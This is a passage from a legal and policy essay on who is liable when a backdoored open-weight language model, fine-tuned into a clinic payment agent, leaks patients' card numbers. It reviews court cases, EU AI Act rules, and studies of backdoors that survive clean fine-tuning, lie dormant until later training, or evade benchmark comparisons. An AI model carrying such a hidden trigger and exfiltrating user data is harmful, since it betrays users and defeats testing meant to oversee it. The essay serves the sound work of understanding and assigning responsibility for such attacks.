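Testing a product against many possible parents also makes a false match more likely. If a test wrongly matches 5% of unrelated pairs, and its errors are independent, checking a product against 50 unrelated models will produce at least one false match about 92% of the time. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that older methods made more false attributions as the pool of candidates grew. The paper's own method tests all the candidates together, removes the one most similar to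 the product, and repeats until the remaining ones are statistically indistinguishable. The removed models form the list of likely ancestors. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 models on average.

With enough prompts, the method has at least a 95% chance of listing every true ancestor in the pool. A court could easily misread this guarantee as a 95% chance that each listed model is an ancestor. Qiu and colleagues tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters, and Nikolić and colleagues stopped at 4 billion, so their error rates may not apply to a much larger commercial model.

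A 2025 dispute over a model's lineage showed why the other side must be able to repeat the analysis. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. The analysis then went offline, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun it.

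### When the first version to misbehave is not the source

A simple search for the earliest faulty version can miss the company that supplied the backdoor. Suppose the downloaded model passes every replay, with and without the trigger, and the theft first appears after fine-tuning. The search would point to the fine-tuner. But fine-tuning may have activated a dormant backdoor already in the base model, of the kind *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes in image models.

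To find where the backdoor entered, investigators could also fine-tune a fresh copy of the suspect base model on harmless, unrelated data, and separately fine-tune a comparable model from another developer on the fine-tuner's data. If only the suspect base model then responds to the trigger, the backdoor probably came with it. If only the other model responds, the fine-tuning data is the more likely source. To tell whether a backdoor in the base model came from the developer or a repackager, investigators would repeat the harmless fine-tuning on the developer's original file.

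This is ordinary experimental reasoning rather than an established forensic method, and it has a serious weakness. A dormant backdoor might become active only after a particular kind of fine-tuning. Harmless data would then leave it inactive, and the base model would wrongly appear to have no backdoor. If neither experiment reproduced the theft, the conclusion would be that the combination of base model and data produced it, and that the tests cannot show who was responsible.

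### Proving which copy a clinic used

Tracing the backdoor to its origin would not show that a particular clinic had the affected version. The heparin patients had similar difficulty showing which company's heparin they had received, and *Pretrial Order Number 21* (Carr, 2010) set deadlines for them to produce their evidence.

Robert Allen's family relied on Ronald Moore, a pharmacist who had worked for Cardinal, the wholesaler that supplied Allen's hospital. Baxter's records showed which contaminated lots went to Cardinal, but Moore could not trace the lot numbers past Cardinal. He assumed that Cardinal and the hospital both kept little stock and used the oldest first, so he could estimate how long they had held the vials. He concluded that Allen had probably received contaminated heparin.

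Judge James Teilborg excluded that conclusion in *Allen v. Am. Capital Ltd*. Federal judges screen expert evidence for reliability before a jury hears it, and Moore's estimate of shelf time had no known error rate. Moore had not asked Cardinal or the hospital how long they stored heparin. For one vial size, he could not explain why Allen's dose would have come from a contaminated shipment of 160 packages rather than a clean shipment of 320 that had arrived four days earlier. Teilborg also found that Moore had selected his data in a way that favoured the family.

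But the judge let Moore testify about the lot numbers Cardinal received, the product codes on the heparin that Cardinal and the hospital bought, and what those codes meant. For months before Allen's treatment, the hospital had bought the relevant vial sizes only from Baxter. This and the medical evidence were enough for a jury to decide whether Allen had received contaminated heparin. Moore did not have to say which of two contaminated lots the dose came from, because the rules on expert evidence do not require certainty.

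A hospital record appeared to show a competitor's product code for Allen's first two doses, so the Ohio court had concluded that Baxter did not make them. Moore found that the code had been obsolete since 2001, and explained that hospitals enter codes by hand and do not routinely update them when they change manufacturers. Teilborg therefore reopened the question of who made the doses. The label on a model's download page could also be wrong because nobody updated it.

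In the clinic case, a log giving the hash of the version each clinic ran would serve the same purpose as a lot number. Without such a log, an expert might argue that the fine-tuner usually updated its clinics within two weeks, so a given clinic had probably received the backdoored version by the date of the theft. This would closely resemble the reasoning Teilborg rejected. Lineage tests would probably fare better than Moore's estimate because they have published error rates, though opponents could object that those rates come from smaller models.

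### Proving that the backdoor caused the loss

Judge James Carr (2011), in *In re Heparin Products Liability Litigation*, distinguished general causation, whether contaminated heparin can cause a type of injury, from specific causation, whether it caused a particular patient's injury. His ruling dealt with general causation and decided which kinds of claim had enough scientific support to continue.

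| Type of claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| First symptoms more than 60 minutes after a dose | Failed, except for HIT |
| HIT, a dangerous fall in the platelets that help blood clot | Survived |
| Bleeding or clotting | Survived |
| Injury from anything other than a bolus (a large dose given at once) | Failed |
| Heparin containing less than 15% OSCS | Survived |
| Conditions outside the CDC's definition of a case | Survived |
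| Sepsis | Deferred until the companies could question an expert |

A surviving claim still had to be proved at trial. Carr accepted that laboratory work, animal experiments and case reports could together support an expert's opinion, even without large statistical studies of patients. But he would not let experts go far beyond their data. They based their theory of delayed symptoms on a study that had observed rising biochemical activity for only an hour, and he held that a plausible theory was not enough. The companies' evidence did not justify their 15% threshold either. In 2014, an appeals court affirmed the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio.

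Reproducing the theft in a sealed environment would strongly support general causation in the clinic case by showing that this model, given this trigger, can send card details to an outsider. Carr's treatment of time is also useful. Symptoms generally had to begin within an hour, but patients could still claim for effects that continued afterwards. Likewise, a log might show the agent sending out a card number within seconds of the trigger, even if the thief did not use the card for three months.

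Proving specific causation depends on each patient's records. A patient would have a strong case if her records showed the trigger, the transmission of her card number and a fraudulent charge the next day. Another patient's claim would fail if he suffered the same fraud while his clinic was still running an older, clean version, because that version had no backdoor to trigger.

The hardest case is a patient whose conversation contained the trigger but whose clinic kept no record of what the agent sent. In an ordinary civil case, she must show that the backdoor more likely than not caused her loss. If the backdoor works only 40% of the time, the trigger alone does not prove this, but the fraud is also evidence. Among 1,000 such patients, the agent would leak 400 card numbers. If thieves used half of them, there would be 200 victims. If 1% of the other 600 patients suffered unrelated fraud,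 that would add six. There would then be about a 97% chance that the backdoor caused any given victim's loss. These rates are invented, and an expert who could not measure the real ones would face the objection that defeated Moore.

The fine-tuner could also propose another cause, such as a breach at a shop where the patient used the same card. The medical experts hired by Allen's family faced a similar argument, because heart attacks and blood clots also happen without contaminated heparin. Teilborg allowed them to testify because they had considered Allen's symptoms as a whole and weighed the alternatives. An investigator could use bank records to weigh other explanations for the patient's loss, and would have a much stronger case if dozens of patients with little else in common had lost money after using the same agent.

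### When the developer withholds its training records

Lineage tests work from a model's weights or its answers, so patients do not need the developer's training records to establish the model's ancestry. The records matter more for fault, because they could show whether the developer planted the backdoor, bought poisoned data, or ignored a warning.

In a US federal court, the patients could ask a judge to order the developer to hand over the records. If the developer disobeyed, the judge could treat disputed facts as proved or even enter judgment against it. If electronic records have been lost, however, a judge can tell jurors to presume that they were unfavourable only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of them. A developer that routinely deletes its training data might therefore escape that penalty if it deleted the data before it had reason to expect a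 lawsuit. The EU's new product liability rules are tougher in one respect, because a court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

These powers are of little use against an anonymous uploader or a foreign developer with no assets the court can reach. The patients should still ask for the records. Teilborg faulted Moore for being uncertain about facts he could reasonably have obtained, and an expert whose request the developer had refused would be in a better position than one who never asked.

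### When nobody can identify the source

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered a plaintiff who could not identify the maker of the drug she said had injured her. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her, and Sindell later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made DES, and too many years had passed for her to trace her mother's pills to one of them.

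The court let her sue without identifying the company, provided she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would pay a part of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved it could not have made the pills her mother took. On a $1 million award, a company with 20% of the market would pay $200,000. The court reasoned that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its product had caused. Several other states have refused to adopt this rule, known as market-share liability.

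The rule fits most backdoor cases badly. DES makers all used the same formula, so every company's pills carried the same danger, whereas a backdoor normally affects one model or one altered copy. Charging every developer of open-weight models according to its popularity would make companies pay for a defect their products never had. A market for free models would also be hard to define. One download might end up in 200 clinics and another might be deleted the same day, so download counts are a poor measure of how much harm each developer's model could have done.

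The rule makes more sense if several repackagers distributed identical copies of one backdoored model and the fine-tuner kept no record of which copy it used. The copies would be equally dangerous and have the same hash. Download counts might roughly indicate each repackager's share. But the patients would need to find repackagers responsible for a substantial part of the downloads, and many of these repackagers could be individuals with little money.

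Unlike Sindell, the clinic's patients also know which company sold the agent. If the law holds that company liable for the defect, they can recover from it without knowing where the backdoor came from. Identifying the source would then matter mainly to the fine-tuner, when it tried to recover its money from someone further up the supply chain.

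## Deciding whether fine-tuning makes the fine-tuner the maker

Suppose investigators show that the clinic agent's backdoor came from the base model. The base model's developer could still argue that the fine-tuner changed the model so much that the result was a new product, for which the fine-tuner should be solely responsible. The fine-tuner would reply that the model was already dangerous when downloaded.

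Under product liability law, a court could treat the base model as a defective component, which would keep its developer liable for the harm it caused inside the finished agent. The court could instead treat fine-tuning as a substantial modification, which would make the fine-tuner a maker and might release the developer. No court is known to have chosen between these doctrines for a backdoored model.

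The choice probably matters less to the patients than to the companies. In American law, a company that sells a finished product is normally liable for defects in its parts, so if the agent counted as a product, the fine-tuner could be liable whichever way the court chose. The court's choice would mainly determine whether the developer was liable too.

### The American component rule

Courts often take the component rule from section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, published this summary of the law in 1998, and it binds only the courts that adopt it. Section 5 makes the supplier of a component liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

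- The component was defective in itself, and its defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

A supplier that sells a sound component and takes no part in designing the finished product is not liable, even if that product is dangerous. In 1996 a federal appeals court applied this rule to DuPont, which had sold Teflon to Vitek, a maker of jaw implants that broke down inside patients. The court found DuPont not liable because Teflon was safe for many other uses and DuPont had not designed the implants.

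The rule does not protect a supplier whose component was itself defective. The official commentary on section 5 extends this to raw materials, so a company that sells contaminated material is liable for the harm the contamination causes. SPL's heparin was contaminated, and the lawyers for Steven Johansen's estate reported a verdict against both SPL and Baxter.

By the same reasoning, a base model that already contained a working backdoor when the fine-tuner downloaded it would be a defective component, and its developer would be liable even if it had never heard of the clinic agent. If a repackager added the backdoor, the defective component would be the repackager's copy, not the developer's original. If the fine-tuner's own data taught the model to misbehave, as in the insecure-code experiment, the developer's position would be more like DuPont's, and it would be liable only if it had helped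 to design the agent. Technical advice about a component does not normally count as helping with the design, and a published guide to fine-tuning probably wouldn't either.

These are inferences, and a developer could dispute them on several grounds. It could deny that software is a product, or argue that it gave the model away. Section 5 covers companies in the business of selling or otherwise distributing components, and the Restatement includes those that give away products to promote their business. A developer that releases a free model to attract customers to its paid services could therefore be covered, though a hobbyist who uploads a model for fun probably would not be.

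The parties could also dispute the kind of defect. Under the Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was. A model poisoned by an outsider departs from what its developer intended. But manufacturing defects usually affect only some units, while every copy of a poisoned model has the same fault. The developer could therefore argue that the fault is a design defect, which would require the patients to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. They could point to the same model without the backdoor, though they might then have to explain how the developer could have produced it.

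### Changes that release the original maker

American courts have long asked whether a product reached the injured person without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker hurt his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not responsible for an alteration that destroyed a key safety feature, even if it was foreseeable.

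Other courts give more weight to foreseeability. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg quote a 1995 Ohio decision in which the court said that failing to design against foreseeable misuse can itself be a defect. This reasoning helps a fine-tuner, because the developer of an open-weight model expects people to fine-tune it and often advertises how easy that is.

Even the New York rule seems a poor defence for the developer of a backdoored model. The employer in *Robinson* disabled a guard that protected the worker. A company that trains a model on billing conversations disables no guard against the backdoor, because the model never had one. The defence would fit better if someone had removed the model's refusals and then complained that it obeyed dangerous requests.

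Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer. The new manufacturer can escape liability if the defect lies in a part that its modification did not affect. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 2026.

That exception makes sense for a car, where a garage that replaces the brakes has not touched the steering. It is much harder to apply to a language model. Full fine-tuning can adjust every parameter, including those that store the backdoor, so there may be no unaffected part. Some methods save computing resources by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of additional ones. A fine-tuner that used such a method could argue more convincingly that the defect lay in the part it left alone.

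### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally its developer, to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate and reduce that risk. The Act does not specify how much fine-tuning a company must do to become a provider.

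In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines to fill this gap. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

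A common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in training a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens processed

Suppose the clinic agent's base model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The fine-tuner then trains it on 50,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 150 million tokens.

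| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 150 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The fine-tuner has used 0.001% of the original compute. To reach the threshold, it would have to process 5 trillion tokens, or 5 billion conversations of the same length. These numbers are invented, but most real fine-tuning also falls far short of the threshold. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) report in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

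Some companies could exceed the compute threshold. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that work after the initial training may have taken 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 model. If one company had done that work on another company's base model, it would have used two-thirds as much compute as the original training, twice the threshold. Orrick also notes that the guidelines leave open whether a series of smaller modifications counts together toward it.

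Below the threshold, neither the Act nor the guidelines clearly identify who must ensure that a modified model complies. Orrick interprets this gap as leaving the original provider responsible, even for changes it did not make. The provider may know nothing about those changes, because the Act does not require the modifier to report them. Orrick suggests that providers demand reports, audit rights and indemnities by contract. This works for a commercial licence, but a developer that adds such terms to an open-source licence may lose the Act's exemptions for free and open-source models.

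An exception applies if the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark, roughly as Anysphere did with Composer 2, which it built on Moonshot AI's base model. The name on the product could therefore matter more than how much training went into it.

A fine-tuner that becomes a provider takes on regulatory duties for its modification, but it does not automatically owe the patients anything. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the Act's duties as a guide to what reasonable care requires, and some national laws allow a claim when a company breaches a statute that protects individuals. A fine-tuner that stays below the threshold could still be liable under ordinary law.

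### The separate rule for high-risk systems

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which adds components such as a user interface and has a particular purpose. Certain uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, make a system high-risk. Compute does not decide who counts as the provider of such a system. A company becomes one if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
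- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

Under this rule, a modification is substantial if the system's original compliance assessment did not cover it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. A few hours of fine-tuning could qualify.

An agent that only books appointments and takes payments probably would not be high-risk. If the fine-tuner added a feature that scored patients' creditworthiness before offering them a payment plan, it could become the provider of a high-risk system, even without retraining the model. That status would bring much stricter testing and documentation duties, though it would have no bearing on whether the model had a backdoor.

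### Whether backdoors survive fine-tuning

The Commission chose compute as a sign that a model's capabilities or risks have changed, but compute is a poor guide to whether a backdoor is still there. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to do well on the training examples. If none of them contains the trigger, fine-tuning may leave the hidden behaviour unchanged, however long it runs.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this on small agents built from models such as Qwen and Llama. They began with agents that leaked users' private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared, then fine-tuned them on clean data. On τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines and so resembles the clinic agent's work, the backdoor still worked in more than 90% of trials after as many as 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites,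 it worked in 100%.

The WebArena result is especially striking because the clean data was the poisoned data's source with the malicious examples removed. Even a careful fine-tuner would be unlikely to have data so well matched to the backdoor. Fine-tuning also made the agents better at their ordinary tasks at first, so a company monitoring only its product's performance would have seen an improvement.

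Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for completing a task. Over three rounds, the agent's success on clean tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the backdoor's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The agent could leak data and still complete the task, so the reward did not discourage leaking. This agent had learned its backdoor from data that was only 5% poisoned, whereas the clean fine-tuning tests began with models trained on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned. A backdoor learned from a smaller share of poisoned data might fade sooner under clean fine-tuning.

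Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found much more variation. They studied a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and retrained five models on 50 examples of refusing such requests. "Instruction-trained" models had already been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

| Model | Backdoor success before | Backdoor success after |
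|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 84% | 86% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 96% | 100% |
| Llama, 3 billion, instruction-trained | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 64% | 72% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, instruction-trained | 56% | 6% |

The test used only 50 harmful requests, so the four increases, of one to four requests each, could be due to chance. The fall in the last model, from 28 requests to three, is too large to dismiss as chance. All five models were retrained on the same 50 examples, but only one nearly lost its backdoor, so a court could not have identified that model from the amount of retraining.

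The fine-tuning method could also affect how well a defence worked. Li and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored versions of RoBERTa, an older language model, using two resource-efficient methods on two tasks. The backdoors worked at least 99.7% of the time in every combination. When they added a defence meant to neutralise backdoors during training, success rates ranged from 4% to 100%. For one backdoor and one task, changing only the fine-tuning method raised the rate from 14% to 79%.

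A fine-tuner can also try to overwrite a backdoor it cannot find. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, added a second, known backdoor to models that already had one, to try to displace the first. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training the models to ignore the second backdoor then removed almost all the rest. These results are encouraging for defenders, but they come from a deliberate clean-up in a single 8-billion-parameter model, not from ordinary fine-tuning on a company's own data.

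In some of the backdoors that survived the first step, the original trigger still had an effect but now set off the second backdoor's action, which Huang and colleagues call rerouting. Something similar in a commercial product would raise an awkward legal question. The developer would have supplied the sensitivity to the trigger and the fine-tuner would have supplied the harmful action, so neither could truthfully blame the defect entirely on the other.

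In most of these experiments, the backdoor worked before fine-tuning began. If it survived, the component rule fairly clearly makes the base model's supplier responsible, because the model was already defective when the supplier released it, however much compute the fine-tuner later used.

### Comparing the model before and after

Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, a professor of operations management, agree that compute alone is not enough. They discussed a draft of the one-third test and proposed keeping it but adding "consequence scanning", in which the modifier would work through what could go wrong for everyone the modified model affects. The modifier would become a provider if it crossed the compute threshold or if the scan revealed a major new risk. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass the scan, while fine-tuning on hate speech would fail it no matter how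 small the dataset.

Their test is better than compute alone at identifying risks the fine-tuner introduces, but the scan would probably miss an inherited backdoor. The clinic company would examine its billing conversations, see nothing alarming, and conclude that its change was insubstantial. That may be a fair outcome, since it leaves the developer as the model's only provider, but nobody would have noticed the danger.

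Hacker and Holweg would divide liability by comparing the original model with the modified one. If the original produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, its provider is liable. If it does not, the modification must be the cause, and only the modifier is liable. If both contributed, both may be liable, and the injured person might be able to collect the whole loss from either. They suggest a voluntary repository of original models to make the comparison possible. New legislation could allow courts to presume that a developer was at fault if it had not deposited its model there.

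Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original is a sensible way to handle most of their examples, such as a chatbot that discriminates against insurance applicants because of data its owner added. A backdoor makes the comparison much less reliable, because standard tests of the original would probably not include the trigger and could lead investigators to wrongly clear its developer. They would have to test both versions with the trigger. They may know the trigger after a theft, if the logs survive, but a company testing its product before release would not.

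### A defect that appears only after fine-tuning

Even the right trigger may not reveal a backdoor in the base model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor from a model's original training could be barely visible in the base model and then emerge after further training on clean data.

Applied literally, Hacker and Holweg's comparison would make the fine-tuner responsible for such a backdoor, because the original model passes, the modified one fails, and only the fine-tuning happened in between. Yet the fine-tuner may have used only harmless conversations about bills.

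The theft required both the hidden flaw in the base model and the training that brought it out, so causation alone cannot settle who made the defect. A court would need some other reason to treat the defect as arising before or after the base model was sold or downloaded.

A company might sell plastic pellets for moulding into cups, with a contaminant in them that becomes toxic only when the pellets melt. The pellets would pass any test at room temperature. The cup maker's heat completes the hazard, but few people would say that the cup maker created the defect, because the supplier sold the pellets to be melted and they were unsafe for that use.

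Fine-tuning is an expected use of an open-weight model. If ordinary training on harmless data makes a model steal card numbers, the model was arguably defective when it left the developer, even though the behavior could not yet be observed. On this view, the component rule still applies and the developer remains liable. No court is known to have ruled on this.

The developer could make a serious argument that the base model was safe in every test and became dangerous only when it was integrated into someone else's product. Section 5 protects a supplier in that situation if it stayed out of the product's design. If an outsider had poisoned the training data without the developer's knowledge, the developer might add that it was no more able than the fine-tuner to discover the problem. The developer's argument is stronger if the backdoor emerges only after a kind of training that few customers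 would use.

The inability to detect the flaw matters more for negligence than for whether the model was defective. Contaminated heparin also passed the tests of its day, so undetectability doesn't distinguish the dormant case from that one. The argument about unusual training is more persuasive, at least for an honest developer. A developer that deliberately planted a backdoor to emerge after fine-tuning should not benefit from having hidden it well.

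Hacker and Holweg's comparison could handle some dormant backdoors if investigators tested the original model both before and after harmless fine-tuning. The proposed repository would preserve an original for them to fine-tune.

### Judging fine-tuners by what they control

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, regards fine-tuning as "capability reconfiguration", which changes what a model can do, what risks it poses and where it is suitable for use. The law generally treats fine-tuning as a way of using a model, as if the fine-tuner merely called on abilities the model already had. On Zhang's view, fine-tuners should bear responsibility in proportion to their control over the resulting model.

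Zhang's proposed liability has five elements:

- responsibility based on the ability to control the model
- a duty of care that continues throughout the fine-tuning process
- separate liability for the training data
- an objective test of whether the fine-tuner should have foreseen an expansion of the model's capabilities
- compulsory disclosure of risks and retention of records

The fine-tuner gave the clinic agent access to payment details, and without that access the backdoor might have produced only a strange sentence in a chat window. Because the fine-tuner controlled that access, it seems reasonable to hold them responsible for it, whoever planted the backdoor. The component rule can obscure this responsibility.

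The same principle limits the fine-tuner's responsibility. The fine-tuner controlled its own data and the agent's permissions, but not the developer's training data, which it may have had no way to inspect. If control is the basis of liability, the developer should answer for a backdoor that came with the model. The outcome of Zhang's foreseeability test could depend on whether a court asked if the fine-tuner could have foreseen this particular backdoor or just that a downloaded model might contain one. The patients would find the second much easier to prove, because published research has made that possibility well known.

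The record-keeping duty looks useful under any of these theories. It would also protect the fine-tuner, since a company without the original file and its own training data could struggle to show that the backdoor was there before fine-tuning.

### Regulating fine-tuners directly

Courts decide who made a defective product after someone has been hurt. Legislators could instead put duties on fine-tuners in advance, without asking whether they count as makers. Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make the case for this. Fine-tuners can remove safeguards that the law required the developer to install, and a regulator with power only over developers could not intervene. With direct rules, well-meaning companies would also know what to do, and simple duties such as registration would let the regulator see who was modifying which models.

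A developer might exploit the gap by setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent from doing. Rules on developers are even weaker for open-weight models, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that runs on someone else's computers.

The objections are substantial. There are thousands of fine-tuners, including individuals and small start-ups, and compliance costs would fall hardest on the smallest. Some would leave the market and others would ignore the rules. Many know too little about the underlying model to identify its risks, and this objection is especially strong when the risk is a hidden backdoor. Hacker and Holweg make a similar economic argument for concentrating on developers, because one company acting at the source can spare a thousand others from acting separately. This argument depends on the developer being honest and reachable.

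Williams and colleagues favour regulating developers first. They recommend voluntary guidance for both developers and fine-tuners, a legal requirement for developers to consider how others might modify their models, and duties for some fine-tuners only if evidence of harm justified them. Those duties would apply to a fine-tuner that modified a regulated model and either knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards or had other reason to believe the result might be unacceptably dangerous. The fine-tuner would have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk too far or that it had brought the risk back down.

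The clinic company would probably escape these duties because it did not knowingly weaken any safeguard, and nothing in its own work gave it reason to suspect a backdoor. This approach works well against reckless modification but does little about inherited flaws.

Williams and colleagues also consider drug regulation as a template. A company that makes a generic drug must show that it matches the original in such respects as active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the EU and UK, a manufacturer need only notify the regulator of minor changes to a licensed medicine, but needs prior approval for changes that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. An equivalent for AI might require a fine-tuner to show that its modified model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original.

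Comparing the original and modified models on benchmarks would catch fine-tuning that made a safe model worse. It would miss a backdoor that the benchmarks did not trigger, because both models would pass. Such a backdoor might go unnoticed even when the fine-tuning had changed the model in the way the comparison was supposed to detect.

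## Judging what the base model's developer should have done

Under the component rule, a developer may be liable for a backdoor no matter how careful it was. If a court refuses to treat the model as a product, the patients would have to prove fault, and the developer's conduct would become decisive. Punitive damages and criminal charges also depend on what the developer knew or intended.

The table grades a developer's fault according to ordinary legal doctrine. No court appears to have applied these grades to a backdoored model.

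| What the developer did | Main legal route | What the patients or a prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Planted the backdoor | Fraud, other intentional wrongs, computer crime | The developer hid the behaviour knowingly |
| Let one in through poor control of data or staff | Negligence | A reasonable precaution would probably have prevented the harm |
| Could not reasonably have known | Strict liability, if it applies | The model was defective and the defect caused the loss |

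### If the developer planted the backdoor

In American law, fraud generally requires a knowingly false statement about something important, made to persuade someone to act. That person must have reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. A developer that published a description calling its backdoored model safe would have made such a statement, and actively concealing a defect can also count. The fine-tuner is best placed to sue for fraud because it read the description and downloaded the model. The patients never saw the description, so they would do better to sue over the theft itself.

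Prosecutors could charge wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications and carries up to 20 years in prison. They could also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It punishes anyone who intentionally damages a computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting code, or who breaks into a computer to take information.

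Courts have already applied the damage offence to hidden triggers in ordinary software. In 2025 a federal jury in Ohio convicted Davis Lu, a programmer whose code locked thousands of users out of his employer's network when the company disabled his account. He received a four-year sentence. A model developer, by contrast, only posts a file, which someone else chooses to download and connect to a payment system. The developer might argue that the fine-tuner authorised the model to run, but a prosecutor would answer that nobody authorised the hidden behaviour. Copying card numbers may not "damage" a computer in the Act's sense, so the charge of taking information seems to fit better.

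Drug law has a more direct offence. The FDA explains that under the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012, anyone who knowingly and intentionally adulterates a drug, creating a reasonable probability of death or serious harm to health, faces up to 20 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both. Prosecutors do not have to show that a patient was hurt. The act also covers offences committed abroad if the drug was intended for the United States. No federal statute appears to make planting a backdoor in a model a crime in itself. Even with such a statute, prosecutors would need a defendant, and in the heparin case nobody has publicly identified the people who adulterated the drug.

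Intent is hard to prove from a model's behaviour alone, as the disagreement over Qwen's attempted upload shows. Internal messages, training files written to teach the model to respond to the trigger, or stolen data arriving at the developer's server would be much better evidence.

A single employee might also have planted the backdoor against the developer's wishes. American employers are generally liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their jobs, but usually not for sabotage committed for private reasons. The patients would then have to claim negligence, arguing that the developer had supervised the employee carelessly or given one person too much access.

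### If poor controls let a backdoor in

One well-known test of negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < reduction in probability of harm × size of harm

A developer should probably take more care as more companies build on its model, even if it never meets them. Suppose better controls on data and staff would cost the developer $2 million and cut the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.5%. If the clinic agent were the only product built on the model, the controls would save an expected $50,000 (0.5% of a $10 million loss), and it would be reasonable to omit them. With 100 such products, they would save an expected $5 million, so omitting them would be careless. These numbers are invented,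 and a court would rarely have real ones.

If the developer's competitors take no more care than it does, that is useful evidence in its favour but does not settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind reasonable care. The same objection applies to SPL's defence that nobody in the heparin industry used the tests that would have caught the contaminant.

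The patients' biggest obstacle may be that their loss is purely financial, because many American states restrict negligence claims between strangers for such losses. In 2018 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees of the hospital group UPMC sue after thieves stole their personal data, partly because UPMC had collected and stored it. The clinic agent's fine-tuner might face a similar claim, but the base model's developer never held the patients' data.

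### How drug law treats control of suppliers

American drug law offers a standard for how closely a manufacturer should watch its suppliers. Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a drug counts as adulterated if the controls used to make it fell short of "current good manufacturing practice", even if every vial is pure.

The FDA tells consumers that this kind of adulteration does not necessarily mean anything is wrong with the drug. An article in For The Defense (2011), a magazine for defence lawyers, complained that the word makes jurors think a product is defective. The complaint is self-interested but legally sound, because a patient seeking compensation must still show that a defect or carelessness caused an injury.

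Until 2012 the statute did not specifically mention suppliers, according to Financier Worldwide's *Globalisation leads to new FDA authorities over drug supplier quality*. Federal regulations already required drug makers to have a quality control unit with authority to reject any component (eCFR). Section 711 of FDASIA then amended the statute so that good manufacturing practice includes "managing the risk of and establishing the safety of raw materials". The FDA's view is that this provision took effect without any new regulation.

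FDASIA also changed the law so that a drug counts as adulterated if the factory that made it delays, limits or refuses an inspection. That rule might have given the FDA the grounds to act that it lacked when heparin consolidators turned its inspectors away.

Under section 711, a drug company cannot dismiss a supplier's fraud as the supplier's problem. The same principle would suit developers, but only part of the duty is easy to apply to them. SPL bought crude heparin from a small number of consolidators, whom it could visit and question. A developer may collect text from millions of websites whose owners do not know the developer exists. It can manage the risk that some of the text is malicious, but it cannot confirm that every page is safe.

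### What the data-poisoning study implies for blame

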